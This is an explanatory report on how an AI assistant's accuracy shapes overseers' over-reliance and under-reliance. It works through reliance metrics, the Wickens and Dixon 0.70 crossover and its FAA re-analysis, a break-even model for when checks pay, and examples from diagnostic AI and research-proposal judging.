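# How an AI Assistant's Error Rate Shapes Over-reliance and Under-reliance by the People Who Check It

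## What do misuse and disuse mean, and how is an assistant's error rate measured?

People who use an AI assistant at work usually remain responsible for what it produces, as when a doctor confirms a diagnosis it suggested or a lawyer signs a brief it drafted. The overseer is the person who checks the output and answers for the final decision. An overseer can fail by accepting wrong output or by rejecting correct output. Psychologists and engineers studied both failures in autopilots, alarms and inspection aids for decades before language models existed. Much of that work concerns how often the aid errs.

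A case of accepted error reached New Mexico's highest court in 2026. Defence lawyer Stephen Aarons was appealing a client's murder conviction. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", and filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, Reuters). The court held him in contempt for failing to verify it and fined him $5,000. Aarons said he had not understood the degree to which AI could invent facts, so by his own account he had misjudged the error rate.

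The standard terms come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. It defines use as a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, as in Aarons's brief. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, cites paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefits. Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers who automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

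The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies also rely on human reviewers to catch their AI tools' errors, so a good deal now depends on how often reviewers catch them.

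### Counting the four outcomes

On each item, the assistant is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects its output. The table gives hypothetical counts for 1,000 yes-or-no items, first for an assistant that is right 80% of the time, then for one that is right 95% of the time.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% assistant is right | 720 | 80 (disuse) | 800 |
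| 80% assistant is wrong | 80 (misuse) | 120 | 200 |
| 95% assistant is right | 931 | 19 (disuse) | 950 |
| 95% assistant is wrong | 35 (misuse) | 15 | 50 |

Reliability is the share of all items the assistant gets right, here 0.80 for the weaker assistant and 0.95 for the stronger one, and the error rate is one minus reliability. The wrong-advice acceptance rate is the share of the assistant's errors that the overseer accepts. It is 80/200, or 40%, with the weaker assistant and 35/50, or 70%, with the stronger one. The overseer does much worse on this measure with the stronger assistant, yet the share of all decisions that end up wrong falls from 16% (80 + 80 items) to 5.4% (35 + 19 items).

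The arithmetic behind this is short. Write r for reliability, a for the wrong-advice acceptance rate and d for the share of right advice that the overseer rejects. Then, for yes-or-no items:

share of decisions wrong = (1 − r) × a + r × d

As r rises, a counts for less, so it can climb a long way before it cancels the gain. A finding that people accept 70% of an assistant's mistakes gives no idea of the total harm until one also knows how many mistakes there were. (With more than two possible answers the sum can come out higher, because an overseer who rejects one wrong answer may pick another.)

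The same counts show whether the overseer reduces errors. With the 80% assistant, the overseer rescues 120 items and spoils 80, which leaves 160 errors instead of the 200 that would remain if everything were accepted. With the 95% assistant, the overseer rescues 15 and spoils 19, which leaves four more errors than accepting everything. At that reliability there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, so rejecting 1% of the right ones cancels the benefit of catching 19% of the errors.

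It would be natural to conclude that the second overseer is worse at spotting mistakes, but the figures don't support that. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates the skill of telling right from wrong output from the readiness to object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to the checking of AI-assisted work. The hit rate H is the share of errors the checker corrects, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of true statements the checker changes. Two numbers follow, in which z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

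sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher c means more reluctance to object. In the table, H and FA are 0.60 and 0.10 with the 80% assistant, and 0.30 and 0.02 with the 95% assistant. Sensitivity is 1.53 in both cases, while c rises from 0.51 to 1.29. The two overseers tell good output from bad equally well, but the one with the 95% assistant objects less readily. The paper also warns that a test which scores only hits rewards suspicion, since a checker who rejects everything catches every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds that besides detecting errors, the overseer needs the opportunity and resources to stop, override or change the output.

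All of these measures assume that someone can mark each output right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language-model output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. When output is partly correct, the error rate depends heavily on the unit being marked. If each statement in a 20-statement summary has an independent 5% chance of being false, reliability is 0.95 per statement, but only about 36% of such summaries are free of error.

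### Hits, misses and false alarms

Many older aids gave no written advice and only sounded an alarm or stayed silent. The literature on them names the four possible outcomes. An alarm is a hit if the problem is there and a false alarm if it isn't. Silence is a miss if the problem is there and a correct rejection if it isn't. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the textbook example of breast-cancer screening, in which a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. For 1,000 women, that works out as follows.

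| | Cancer present | Cancer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 hits | 99 false alarms |
| No alarm | 2 misses | 891 correct rejections |

Reliability is hits plus correct rejections, divided by all items: 899/1,000, or about 0.90. Positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is hits divided by hits plus false alarms: 8/107, or about 7%. An aid can therefore be right on about 90% of all items even though more than 90% of its alarms are false. Most of that gap comes from the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs. In this example, a device that never sounded an alarm would have a reliability of 0.99 but would find no cancers.

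A single reliability figure doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed events. The rule of thumb that an aid below about 0.70 is worse than no aid has this limitation because it uses overall reliability.

### Why agreement does not show reliance

Suppose the overseer of the 80% assistant would get 70% of the items right unaided, and that the two make their errors independently. Before seeing any advice, the overseer would agree with the assistant on 620 of the 1,000 items, with both right on 560 and both wrong on 60. High agreement may mean only that both are competent and the cases were easy.

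To get around this, researchers ask people for their own answer first, then show the advice and let them switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which is roughly the ability to follow advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. Twenty of the studies used this procedure. The next table splits the 80% assistant's items this way, with the same totals as before.

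| First answer | Advice | Items | Final answer matches the advice | Final answer differs from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 160 (correct AI reliance) | 80 (incorrect self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 20 (over-reliance) | 120 (correct self-reliance) |

Two ratios summarise the bottom rows. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, which here is 160/240, or 0.67. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong, which here is 120/140, or 0.86. Ideally both would be 1. The ratios exclude the top two rows because, as von Felten and colleagues explain, when the first answer and the advice match, we can't tell whether the person relied on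 the advice or on their own judgment.

Some common measures ignore correctness. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the system's, here 800/1,000. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements on which the person switches to the system's answer, here 180/380, or 47%. An overseer could reach the same 47% by switching only when the system was wrong. Accuracy under initial disagreement, the share of those disagreements on which the final decision is correct, does reflect whether switching helped. Here it is 280/380, or 74%.

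The choice of measure can change a result severalfold. In the first table, the overseer "accepted" 80 wrong outputs. On 60 of these, the overseer had already made the same mistake as the assistant, and on the other 20 the overseer switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The traditional view, as Raees and Papangelis call it, counts all 80 as over-reliance, while the switch-based view counts only the 20 switches. Ten of their 22 studies took the traditional view and ten took the switch-based view, so two papers that both report a rate of over-reliance may have measured different things.

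The answer-first procedure may alter the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) compares experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides shown for three-quarters of a second. When students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, they erred with probability .27 if the aid was wrong and .13 if it was right, which the researchers interpreted as more misuse than disuse. In other experiments, students answered first and chose at the end whether a reward should depend on their own answers or the aid's. Of those who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81% still chose their own. This is a loose comparison between answers on each slide and a single all-or-nothing choice. Still, it gives some reason for caution about work in which the assistant writes the first draft and the overseer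 never records an independent answer.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of "appropriate" reliance, which judges each item separately. By that count, someone who follows a very reliable assistant on one of its rare errors has over-relied, even if following it was the best choice given the information available. Human-AI teams also often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, yet by the same count, most of the loss in those experiments comes from people accepting wrong advice.

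To fix this, they define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. A person over-relies if this probability is higher than it would be for an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. They divide the lost payoff into two parts, one from following the AI too often or too seldom, and one from following it on the wrong items. Two people who each side with the AI in half of their disagreements can lose very different amounts by following it on the wrong items. Misuse therefore has two senses in the literature. It can mean a single event, accepting a wrong output, or a policy of relying on the assistant more than its accuracy warrants. A person can accept a wrong output without having such a policy.

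Combined scores can hide this kind of difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Overall reliance improved because participants followed correct advice more often, and the paper cautions against concluding that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

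### Trust, automation bias and complacency

Questionnaires are easier to use than any of these counts, but they measure trust rather than reliance. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust.

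People's attitudes towards an AI system are moderately linked to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations, and accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

Misuse takes two forms, automation bias (following wrong advice) and complacency (failing to check the advice). Dzindolet and colleagues trace the term "automation bias" to Mosier and Skitka, who coined it in 1996 for using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for information. They trace "complacency" to Wiener, who described it in 1981 as "a low index of suspicion". The two forms overlap because a person who takes the shortcut also checks less.

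Automation bias can be seen in decisions where someone followed wrong advice, whereas complacency can be seen only in what a person failed to open, read or compare. Complacency doesn't affect decisions as long as the aid is right. Lee and See describe the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground without the crew intervening. While the system worked, a crew that never checked the position would have had the same record as one that checked it every hour.

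## Below what accuracy does an assistant leave people worse off than working alone?

The overseer in the earlier example would have been right on 70% of items working alone, and was right on 84% with an assistant that was right on 80%. With a less reliable assistant, the same overseer would have rescued fewer answers and spoiled more. At some reliability, called the crossover reliability, the gains and losses would cancel out. Below it, the person would do better working alone.

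As a rule of thumb, an assistant leaves people worse off than working alone when its accuracy is below about 0.70. This figure comes from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), in which Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments on aids that detect or diagnose something, such as warning systems for pilots.

### Where the figure of 0.70 comes from

Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons of performance on the same task with and without an imperfect aid. They give the number of studies as 20 in their abstract, but Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) count 16 in *Separation Management*, a technical report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that re-examined the work.

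An experiment had to meet four conditions to be included. Participants could see all the information that the aid used. The experiment compared working without an aid to working with one that sometimes erred. The published account gave enough detail to work out the aid's reliability. Participants had either seen the aid make errors in training or knew that it made some. So the figure describes people who could check everything and knew they might need to. It doesn't cover someone like Aarons, who expected a summary free of errors, or someone overseeing an assistant that uses material they can't see.

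Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by statistical significance, not by how much the aid helped or hurt. They counted a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from experiments with several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did worse with a 0.8 aid than with none, and worse still with a 0.6 aid, the 0.8 aid scored −1 and the 0.6 aid scored −2.

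They then fitted a straight line to the 35 scores. The scores rose with reliability, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77). According to their abstract, reliability made more difference under high workload, because busy participants relied on the aid to save attention for their other tasks.

Rein and colleagues point out a weakness in this way of scoring. Statistical significance depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect, so the same loss of performance could score −1 in a large experiment and 0 in a small one. A trivial loss could also score the same as a large one.

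### The FAA's re-analysis

The FAA wanted a minimum standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of coming conflicts between aircraft. Rein and colleagues kept nine of the original studies and added three. They dropped the others mainly because those studies had no comparable condition without an aid, or compared that condition only with an average over several levels of reliability. This gave them 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

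In place of the significance scores they used effect size, d, which is the difference between average performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means that people did better with the aid. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The fitted line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The fitted line crosses zero at a reliability of 0.65, close to the original 0.70. The researchers resampled the 34 comparisons a million times and refitted the line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.72 for the crossover. Reliability accounted for 24% of the variation in effect size. Two comparisons from one visual search experiment, with very large effects of 5.78 and 6.46, strongly influenced the line. Without them, reliability accounted for only 13% of the variation and the crossover moved to 0.62.

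The source of the harmful effects is a bigger problem than the wide interval. Nine of the 34 effects were negative, and all nine came from two studies that used very similar tasks and were run by one research group, which included Wickens and Dixon. In the other ten studies, no aid reduced average performance. Finding a crossover requires effects on both sides of zero, so Rein and colleagues warn that those ten studies alone would not give one.

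Their data include 11 comparisons in which the aid's reliability was below 0.70.

| Task and participants | Reliability of the aid | Effect sizes (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight, students | 0.60 | −2.37, −2.23, −1.01, 0.37 |
| Operating unmanned aircraft, pilots and students | 0.64 | −0.78, −0.68, −0.43, −0.42 |
| Artificial visual search, participants not described | 0.67 | 2.89, 3.23 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 0.67 | 0.07 |

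The top two rows come from the research group that found all the harm. The table is weak evidence that aids turn from harmful to helpful at a reliability of 0.65, because the task and the research group also change at that point. The unmanned-aircraft study also had two slightly negative effects at 0.80, though neither was significant.

All nine negative effects were on tasks that participants performed alongside a more important one, and none were among the 22 comparisons where the measured task was the main or only one. A poor aid may therefore hurt performance mainly when people are too busy to check it. These data aren't enough to confirm this, because the studies of secondary tasks also included most of the least reliable aids.

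The studies also differed in what they counted toward reliability. Some left out correct rejections, the occasions when the aid rightly stayed silent, while in others these made up as much as 95% of all events. One aid had a reliability of 0.95 although it caught only 40% of the signals. A crossover fitted to such a mix of studies therefore doesn't correspond to an exact level of reliability. The researchers tried the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and positive predictive value instead, but none of them consistently predicted how much the aid helped.

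Finally, most participants were not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues suspected that experienced controllers, who already perform at a high level, might do worse even with an aid that was right 80% or 90% of the time. But in the one study of certified controllers, performance was almost unchanged with an aid of 0.67 reliability and moderately better with one of 0.75. Still, there is good reason to expect the crossover to depend on skill.

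### Why there is a crossover, and why it moves

In a simple model, a person answers each item before seeing the assistant's advice. The person's answer is right with probability h, the unaided accuracy, and the advice is right with probability r. Their errors are independent. When the advice contradicts the person's answer, the person switches to it with probability a_c if the advice is correct, and with probability a_w if the advice is wrong and the person was right.

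Advice can change the result in only two ways. It rescues an item when the person was wrong, the advice is right and the person switches, which happens with probability (1 − h) × r × a_c. It spoils an item when the person was right, the advice is wrong and the person switches, which happens with probability h × (1 − r) × a_w. Therefore:

accuracy with the assistant = h + r(1 − h)a_c − (1 − r)h a_w

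The person breaks even when rescues equal spoiled items. Setting the last two terms equal and rearranging gives:

r / (1 − r) = (a_w / a_c) × h / (1 − h)

The left side is the odds that the assistant is right, and the last term is the odds that the person is right. The ratio a_w/a_c measures discernment. It is 1 for someone who switches to wrong advice as readily as to right advice, and 0 for someone who never switches to wrong advice.

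A person who is right 70% of the time and has no discernment accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice (a_w = a_c). Their odds of being right are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the assistant must match those odds, so the crossover is 0.70. This person in effect replaces some of their own answers with the assistant's at random, so they gain only if the assistant's answers are better on average.

If the same person is half as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice, the required odds fall to 1.17 and the crossover to 0.54. An assistant that is clearly less accurate than the person can then help, because the person is more likely to accept its right answers than its wrong ones. For someone equally discerning who is right 90% of the time, the required odds are 4.5 and the crossover is 0.82. The next table gives the crossover for a wider range of people.

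| Unaided accuracy | a_w equal to a_c | a_w half of a_c | a_w a quarter of a_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The crossover therefore depends on how accurate a person is alone and how well they can tell good advice from bad. It is 0.70 for a person of middling accuracy who can't tell them apart, and almost exactly 0.70 for a very accurate person who is good at it. An assistant that is right 65% of the time would help a novice who can't recognise bad advice, but would make an expert who can't recognise it much less accurate. This is why the suspicion about air traffic controllers makes sense. But expertise probably also helps people recognise bad advice, which lowers the crossover again and may be why the certified controllers came to no harm.

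The overseer from the earlier example had a great deal of discernment, with a_c at 67% and a_w at only 14%. With unaided accuracy of 0.70, this puts the crossover at 0.33. (The 14% leaves out the shared mistakes that are included in this overseer's wrong-advice acceptance rate of 40%.)

The formula also accounts for the finding about workload. Each percentage point of reliability that an assistant gains raises the person's accuracy by (1 − h)a_c + h a_w percentage points. If someone gives way in 40% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, a ten-point gain in reliability raises their accuracy by four points. If a busy person gives way in 90% of them, the same gain raises their accuracy by nine points. Lack of time to check probably also brings a_w closer to a_c, which moves the crossover up towards the person's unaided accuracy. But time pressure is likely to lower that accuracy, so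 the crossover for busy people could move either way.

People and assistants often find the same items hard, in which case their errors are not independent. This overlap doesn't change the crossover for someone without discernment, which is always their own unaided accuracy. It does change the crossover for someone who is half as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. With the greatest possible overlap, an assistant less accurate than the person is never right where the person is wrong, so it can only do harm. The crossover for such a person with 70% accuracy then rises from 0.54 to 0.70.

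The calculation gives spoiled and rescued answers equal weight. If spoiling an answer does k times as much harm as rescuing one does good, the right-hand side of the formula has to be multiplied by k. With k = 2, the discerning person with 70% accuracy again needs an assistant with 70% reliability. The formula also leaves out time, although many people use an assistant mainly to save time and might accept a small loss of accuracy in return.

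The formula also assumes that people work as carefully with the assistant as without it. An overseer who stops forming independent answers has a lower h than a test of their unaided work would show. People also may not stop using an assistant once its accuracy falls below their crossover. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe review earlier work and note that people may keep depending on an aid with a reliability below about 0.75 even when they would do better to ignore it.

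### Beating the person, or beating the better of the two

An assistant above the crossover makes a person more accurate than they would be alone, but the two together may still be no more accurate than the assistant alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for a combination that does better than the human alone, and "human-AI synergy" for one that does better than both the human alone and the AI alone.

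Their meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (augmentation) but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone (no synergy). Combinations tended to lose accuracy in decision tasks and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

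Another of their results is more useful for the question of a fixed threshold. Combining people and AI brought gains over the better of the two when people alone were better than the AI alone, and losses when the AI alone was better. So the AI's accuracy relative to the person's mattered, as expected from the formula. Because the comparison is with the better of the two and not with the person alone, this doesn't directly test the crossover. But it does make it seem unlikely that a single figure would work for all people and tasks.

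The same arithmetic shows when synergy is possible. A person improves on the assistant by keeping a right answer against wrong advice, and makes things worse by keeping a wrong answer against right advice. The combination therefore beats the assistant alone only if:

r / (1 − r) < [(1 − a_w) / (1 − a_c)] × h / (1 − h)

Take, for example, a person with an unaided accuracy of 0.70 who switches to right advice half the time and to wrong advice a quarter of the time. The combination beats the person only if the assistant's accuracy is above 0.54, and it beats the assistant only if that accuracy is below 0.78. Synergy, where the combination beats both, occurs only between these limits. For someone with no discernment, who switches to right and wrong advice equally often, both limits are 0.70, so the combination can never beat the better of the two.

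| Reliability of the assistant | Person alone | Assistant alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 95% | 83% |

With the 0.95 assistant, the person makes far fewer errors than when working alone, but more than three times as many as the assistant would make alone. Which comparison matters depends on whether the assistant could realistically act alone. If a person must make the decision, the relevant comparison is with the person alone, and better use of the assistant could close the gap between the person's 83% accuracy and the assistant's 95%.

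The range in this example extends 16 points below the person's own accuracy but only 8 points above it. That is because the person gives way too seldom to profit from an assistant much better than they are. Such reluctance is one possible explanation for the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. (The table holds the person's rates of switching constant, and real people would presumably switch more often as the assistant improved.)

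Earlier research on automated aids supports this. Wickens and Colcombe summarise it as showing that people perform better with an aid more reliable than themselves than they would alone, but worse than if they had simply depended on the aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present, with and without an aid that gave both a judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The aid had a sensitivity (d′) of 3, which means it would be right about 93% of the time if signals were as common as non-signals and it favoured neither answer. The researchers compared the participants' results with several mathematical models of how two sources of information might combine, from perfectly efficient to very inefficient, and found that the results came close to the least efficient models. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently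 than people did with the aid, and the researchers took this as evidence of strong disuse of the aid.

A study that measured only whether the aid did harm would not detect this disuse. Disuse also limits what an experiment can show about the crossover. People who largely ignore an aid will do about as well with a poor one as with none, so when an experiment finds no harm, the aid may have been good enough or people may have largely ignored it.

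### Two AI systems on either side of the crossover

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is far above the crossover, at least for the doctors and cases in its test. Its several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose further tests before settling on an answer. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right on 80%, against 47% for physicians. Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials were right on 22% of them.

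These figures compare physicians alone with the system alone, so they don't measure how physicians would do with its advice, but they can go into the formula. With h at 0.36, r at 0.83 and independent errors, a physician would have to be nearly nine times as likely to switch to a wrong diagnosis as to a right one before the system made the physician less accurate. For the emergency cases, the figure is four and a half times. Even a physician who couldn't tell right advice from wrong, and accepted the system's diagnosis in half of all disagreements, would go from 36% to about 60% on the hard cases.

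That would still be 23 percentage points below the system alone. To improve on the system, the physician would have to be nearly nine times as likely to reject a wrong diagnosis as a right one. A physician who rejected 5% of its correct diagnoses would need to reject at least 43% of its wrong ones just to match its accuracy. With perfect discernment, the physician and system together would reach about 89%, so on cases like these an overseer can lower accuracy much more than raise it. The possible gain would be even smaller if the physician and system tended to make mistakes on the same cases.

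The physicians in the comparison would not normally see such cases. Park reports that the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams of doctors handle diagnoses this difficult in real hospitals. A specialist has a higher h, and therefore a higher crossover, but the generalists' 36% does not show how much higher. The test was also simulated and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, did not establish any effect on patients. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), most comparisons of this kind have the same limitation, since recent AI models match or outperform clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but mostly in simulated vignettes and structured case histories.

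In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI safety research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. The resulting test has 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from judgements the researchers felt strongly about, in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues then asked AI models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced human researcher. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance (50%).

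Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it.

A researcher who is right 77% of the time unaided, and who switches to a model's wrong choices as readily as to its right ones, does worse with any model that is less than 77% accurate. The best model was 60% accurate. If the researcher switched in half of their disagreements with that model, accuracy would fall from 77% to between 68% and 69%. With a model at chance, it would fall to between 63% and 64%. To gain anything from the 60% model, the researcher would have to be less than 45% as likely to switch to its wrong choices as to its right ones. That is possible if the model gives reasons the researcher can check, but the test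 did not measure this.

The human figure only approximates one person choosing between two proposals, because each proposal's score comes from a researcher in a different discussion pair. A more usual measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. One reader of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The answer key also consists of researchers' preferences, so a model would lose marks for detecting something they had all missed.

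Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance at choosing between research proposals, even though both were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents. The test covered only that choice, however, and a model that is poor at it might still give useful advice on other parts of research, such as how to run an experiment.

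## How much should people's reliance change with the error rate, and how much does it change?

The crossover calculation held a person's habits constant while the assistant's reliability changed, but real overseers can rely more on a good assistant and check a poor one more often. How far they should adjust depends on how much effort a check takes and how much loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a check is worth its cost

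Suppose an assistant's output is wrong with probability e. If there is an error, a check finds it with probability d. An error that nobody catches costs L, and the check itself costs c. On average, a check pays for itself when:

e × d × L > c

Suppose an assistant prepares a firm's invoices. An uncaught error costs the firm $500, a check finds 60% of errors, and each check costs $5 in staff time. If 2% of invoices are wrong, a check saves $6 on average, more than its $5 cost. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $3, so the firm loses money by checking. The break-even error rate is about 1.7%. The next table shows the total cost of errors and checks for 1,000 invoices.

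| Error rate | Check nothing | Check everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $15,000 |

If the overseer can't tell a risky invoice from a safe one, the firm should check every invoice at a 2% error rate and none at 1%. Checking half is never the cheapest policy. Partial checking makes sense when some invoices are visibly riskier than others. Suppose the error rate is 1% overall, but 100 of the 1,000 invoices come from a supplier with messy paperwork, and 8% of those are wrong. Checking only those 100 costs $500 and prevents $2,400 of losses on average.

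High reliability alone doesn't justify skipping checks, because the threshold also depends on how much an uncaught error costs. If an uncaught error cost $50,000, a $5 check would save money on average even with one error in 5,000 outputs. The rule also assumes that checkers don't introduce errors. If the checker in the example turned one correct invoice in 200 into a wrong one, at the same $500 each, checking would no longer save money at an error rate of 2%.

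Someone who doesn't check a very reliable aid therefore isn't necessarily at fault. Moray and Inagaki argued this in 2000 about the operators of automated systems. They objected that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals, when their behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety). At an error rate of 1%, the firm's cheapest policy lets all ten bad invoices through. An investigator who looked at only one of them would find an employee who hadn't checked it, and could easily mistake a sensible policy for negligence.

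The same article describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones to replace the label "complacency" with two more specific ones, risk perception and risk tolerance. An employee who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 2% has misperceived the risk, and better information would help. It would not help an employee who knows the rate is 2% and still skips the checks, because that employee is tolerating the risk.

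*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* measured how efficiently people divided their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks was automated. The most efficient strategy was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. The checking rule can also give this result if every reliability tested falls on the same side of the threshold. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored it relatively inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which isn't what one would expect if they were growing complacent.

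Researchers need to know the best choice before they can call people's reliance wrong. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that an experiment can show biased decisions only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice, including how the researchers would score them. Only 10 of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions met this standard.

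### People check less as an aid improves

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect diagnostic aid while also doing another task. Where the data allowed, Schuler separated cases where people accepted the aid's output without checking from cases where they looked at the underlying information first. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, for each ten-point improvement in the aid.

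| What improves by 10 points | Accepted without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are true | +7.4 | −5.2 |
| Share of silences that are correct | +8.9 | −9.0 |

People respond to the error rate, and in the right direction. When Schuler used overall accuracy instead, acceptance without checking rose by 5.7 points for each ten-point improvement. Each result for acceptance draws on nine to twelve articles. The results for checking are much less certain because they come from three articles on alarms and two on silences.

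The first figure in the table corresponds to a slope of 0.74, so acceptance changes by less than the aid's accuracy does. This doesn't necessarily mean that people adjust too little, because a slope of 1 isn't the ideal. Under the checking rule, a person whose items all look alike should check everything until the aid's accuracy reaches the threshold and nothing after that, which would appear on a graph as a single step. If the threshold differed between people and tasks, the average would still rise gradually, even if everyone followed the rule perfectly.

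Schuler separated the studies that recorded only agreement with the aid from the rest, because agreement can rise without any increase in reliance. Someone who never relied on the aid and always looked up the correct answer would agree with an aid that is 70% accurate on 70% of items and with one that is 90% accurate on 90%, so their agreement would rise with the aid's accuracy at a slope of exactly 1.

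In the pooled data, people were as likely to check as to accept without checking when about 70% of alarms, or about 60% of silences, were correct. Schuler notes that 70% is close to Wickens and Dixon's crossover, and suggests that people were checking appropriately. That seems too generous, because Wickens and Dixon compared working with an aid to working without one, while people here were choosing between checking the aid's output and accepting it. The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does and how much work a check takes. It is above 98% in the invoice example, but could be far below 70% where errors do little harm and checks are slow.

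One of Schuler's own experiments gives better evidence that people can adjust sensibly. Participants looked for threats in images with the help of an aid while doing a tracking task. They learned the outcome of each trial, and over time their behaviour moved closer to a strategy that Schuler had calculated to be optimal, though Schuler cautions that the strategy needs more testing. In further studies with the same kind of task, participants gave up some accuracy in detecting threats to pay more attention to tracking. Because checking the aid takes attention away from tracking, this trade may be sensible, even though a measure of detection accuracy alone would count it as a failure.

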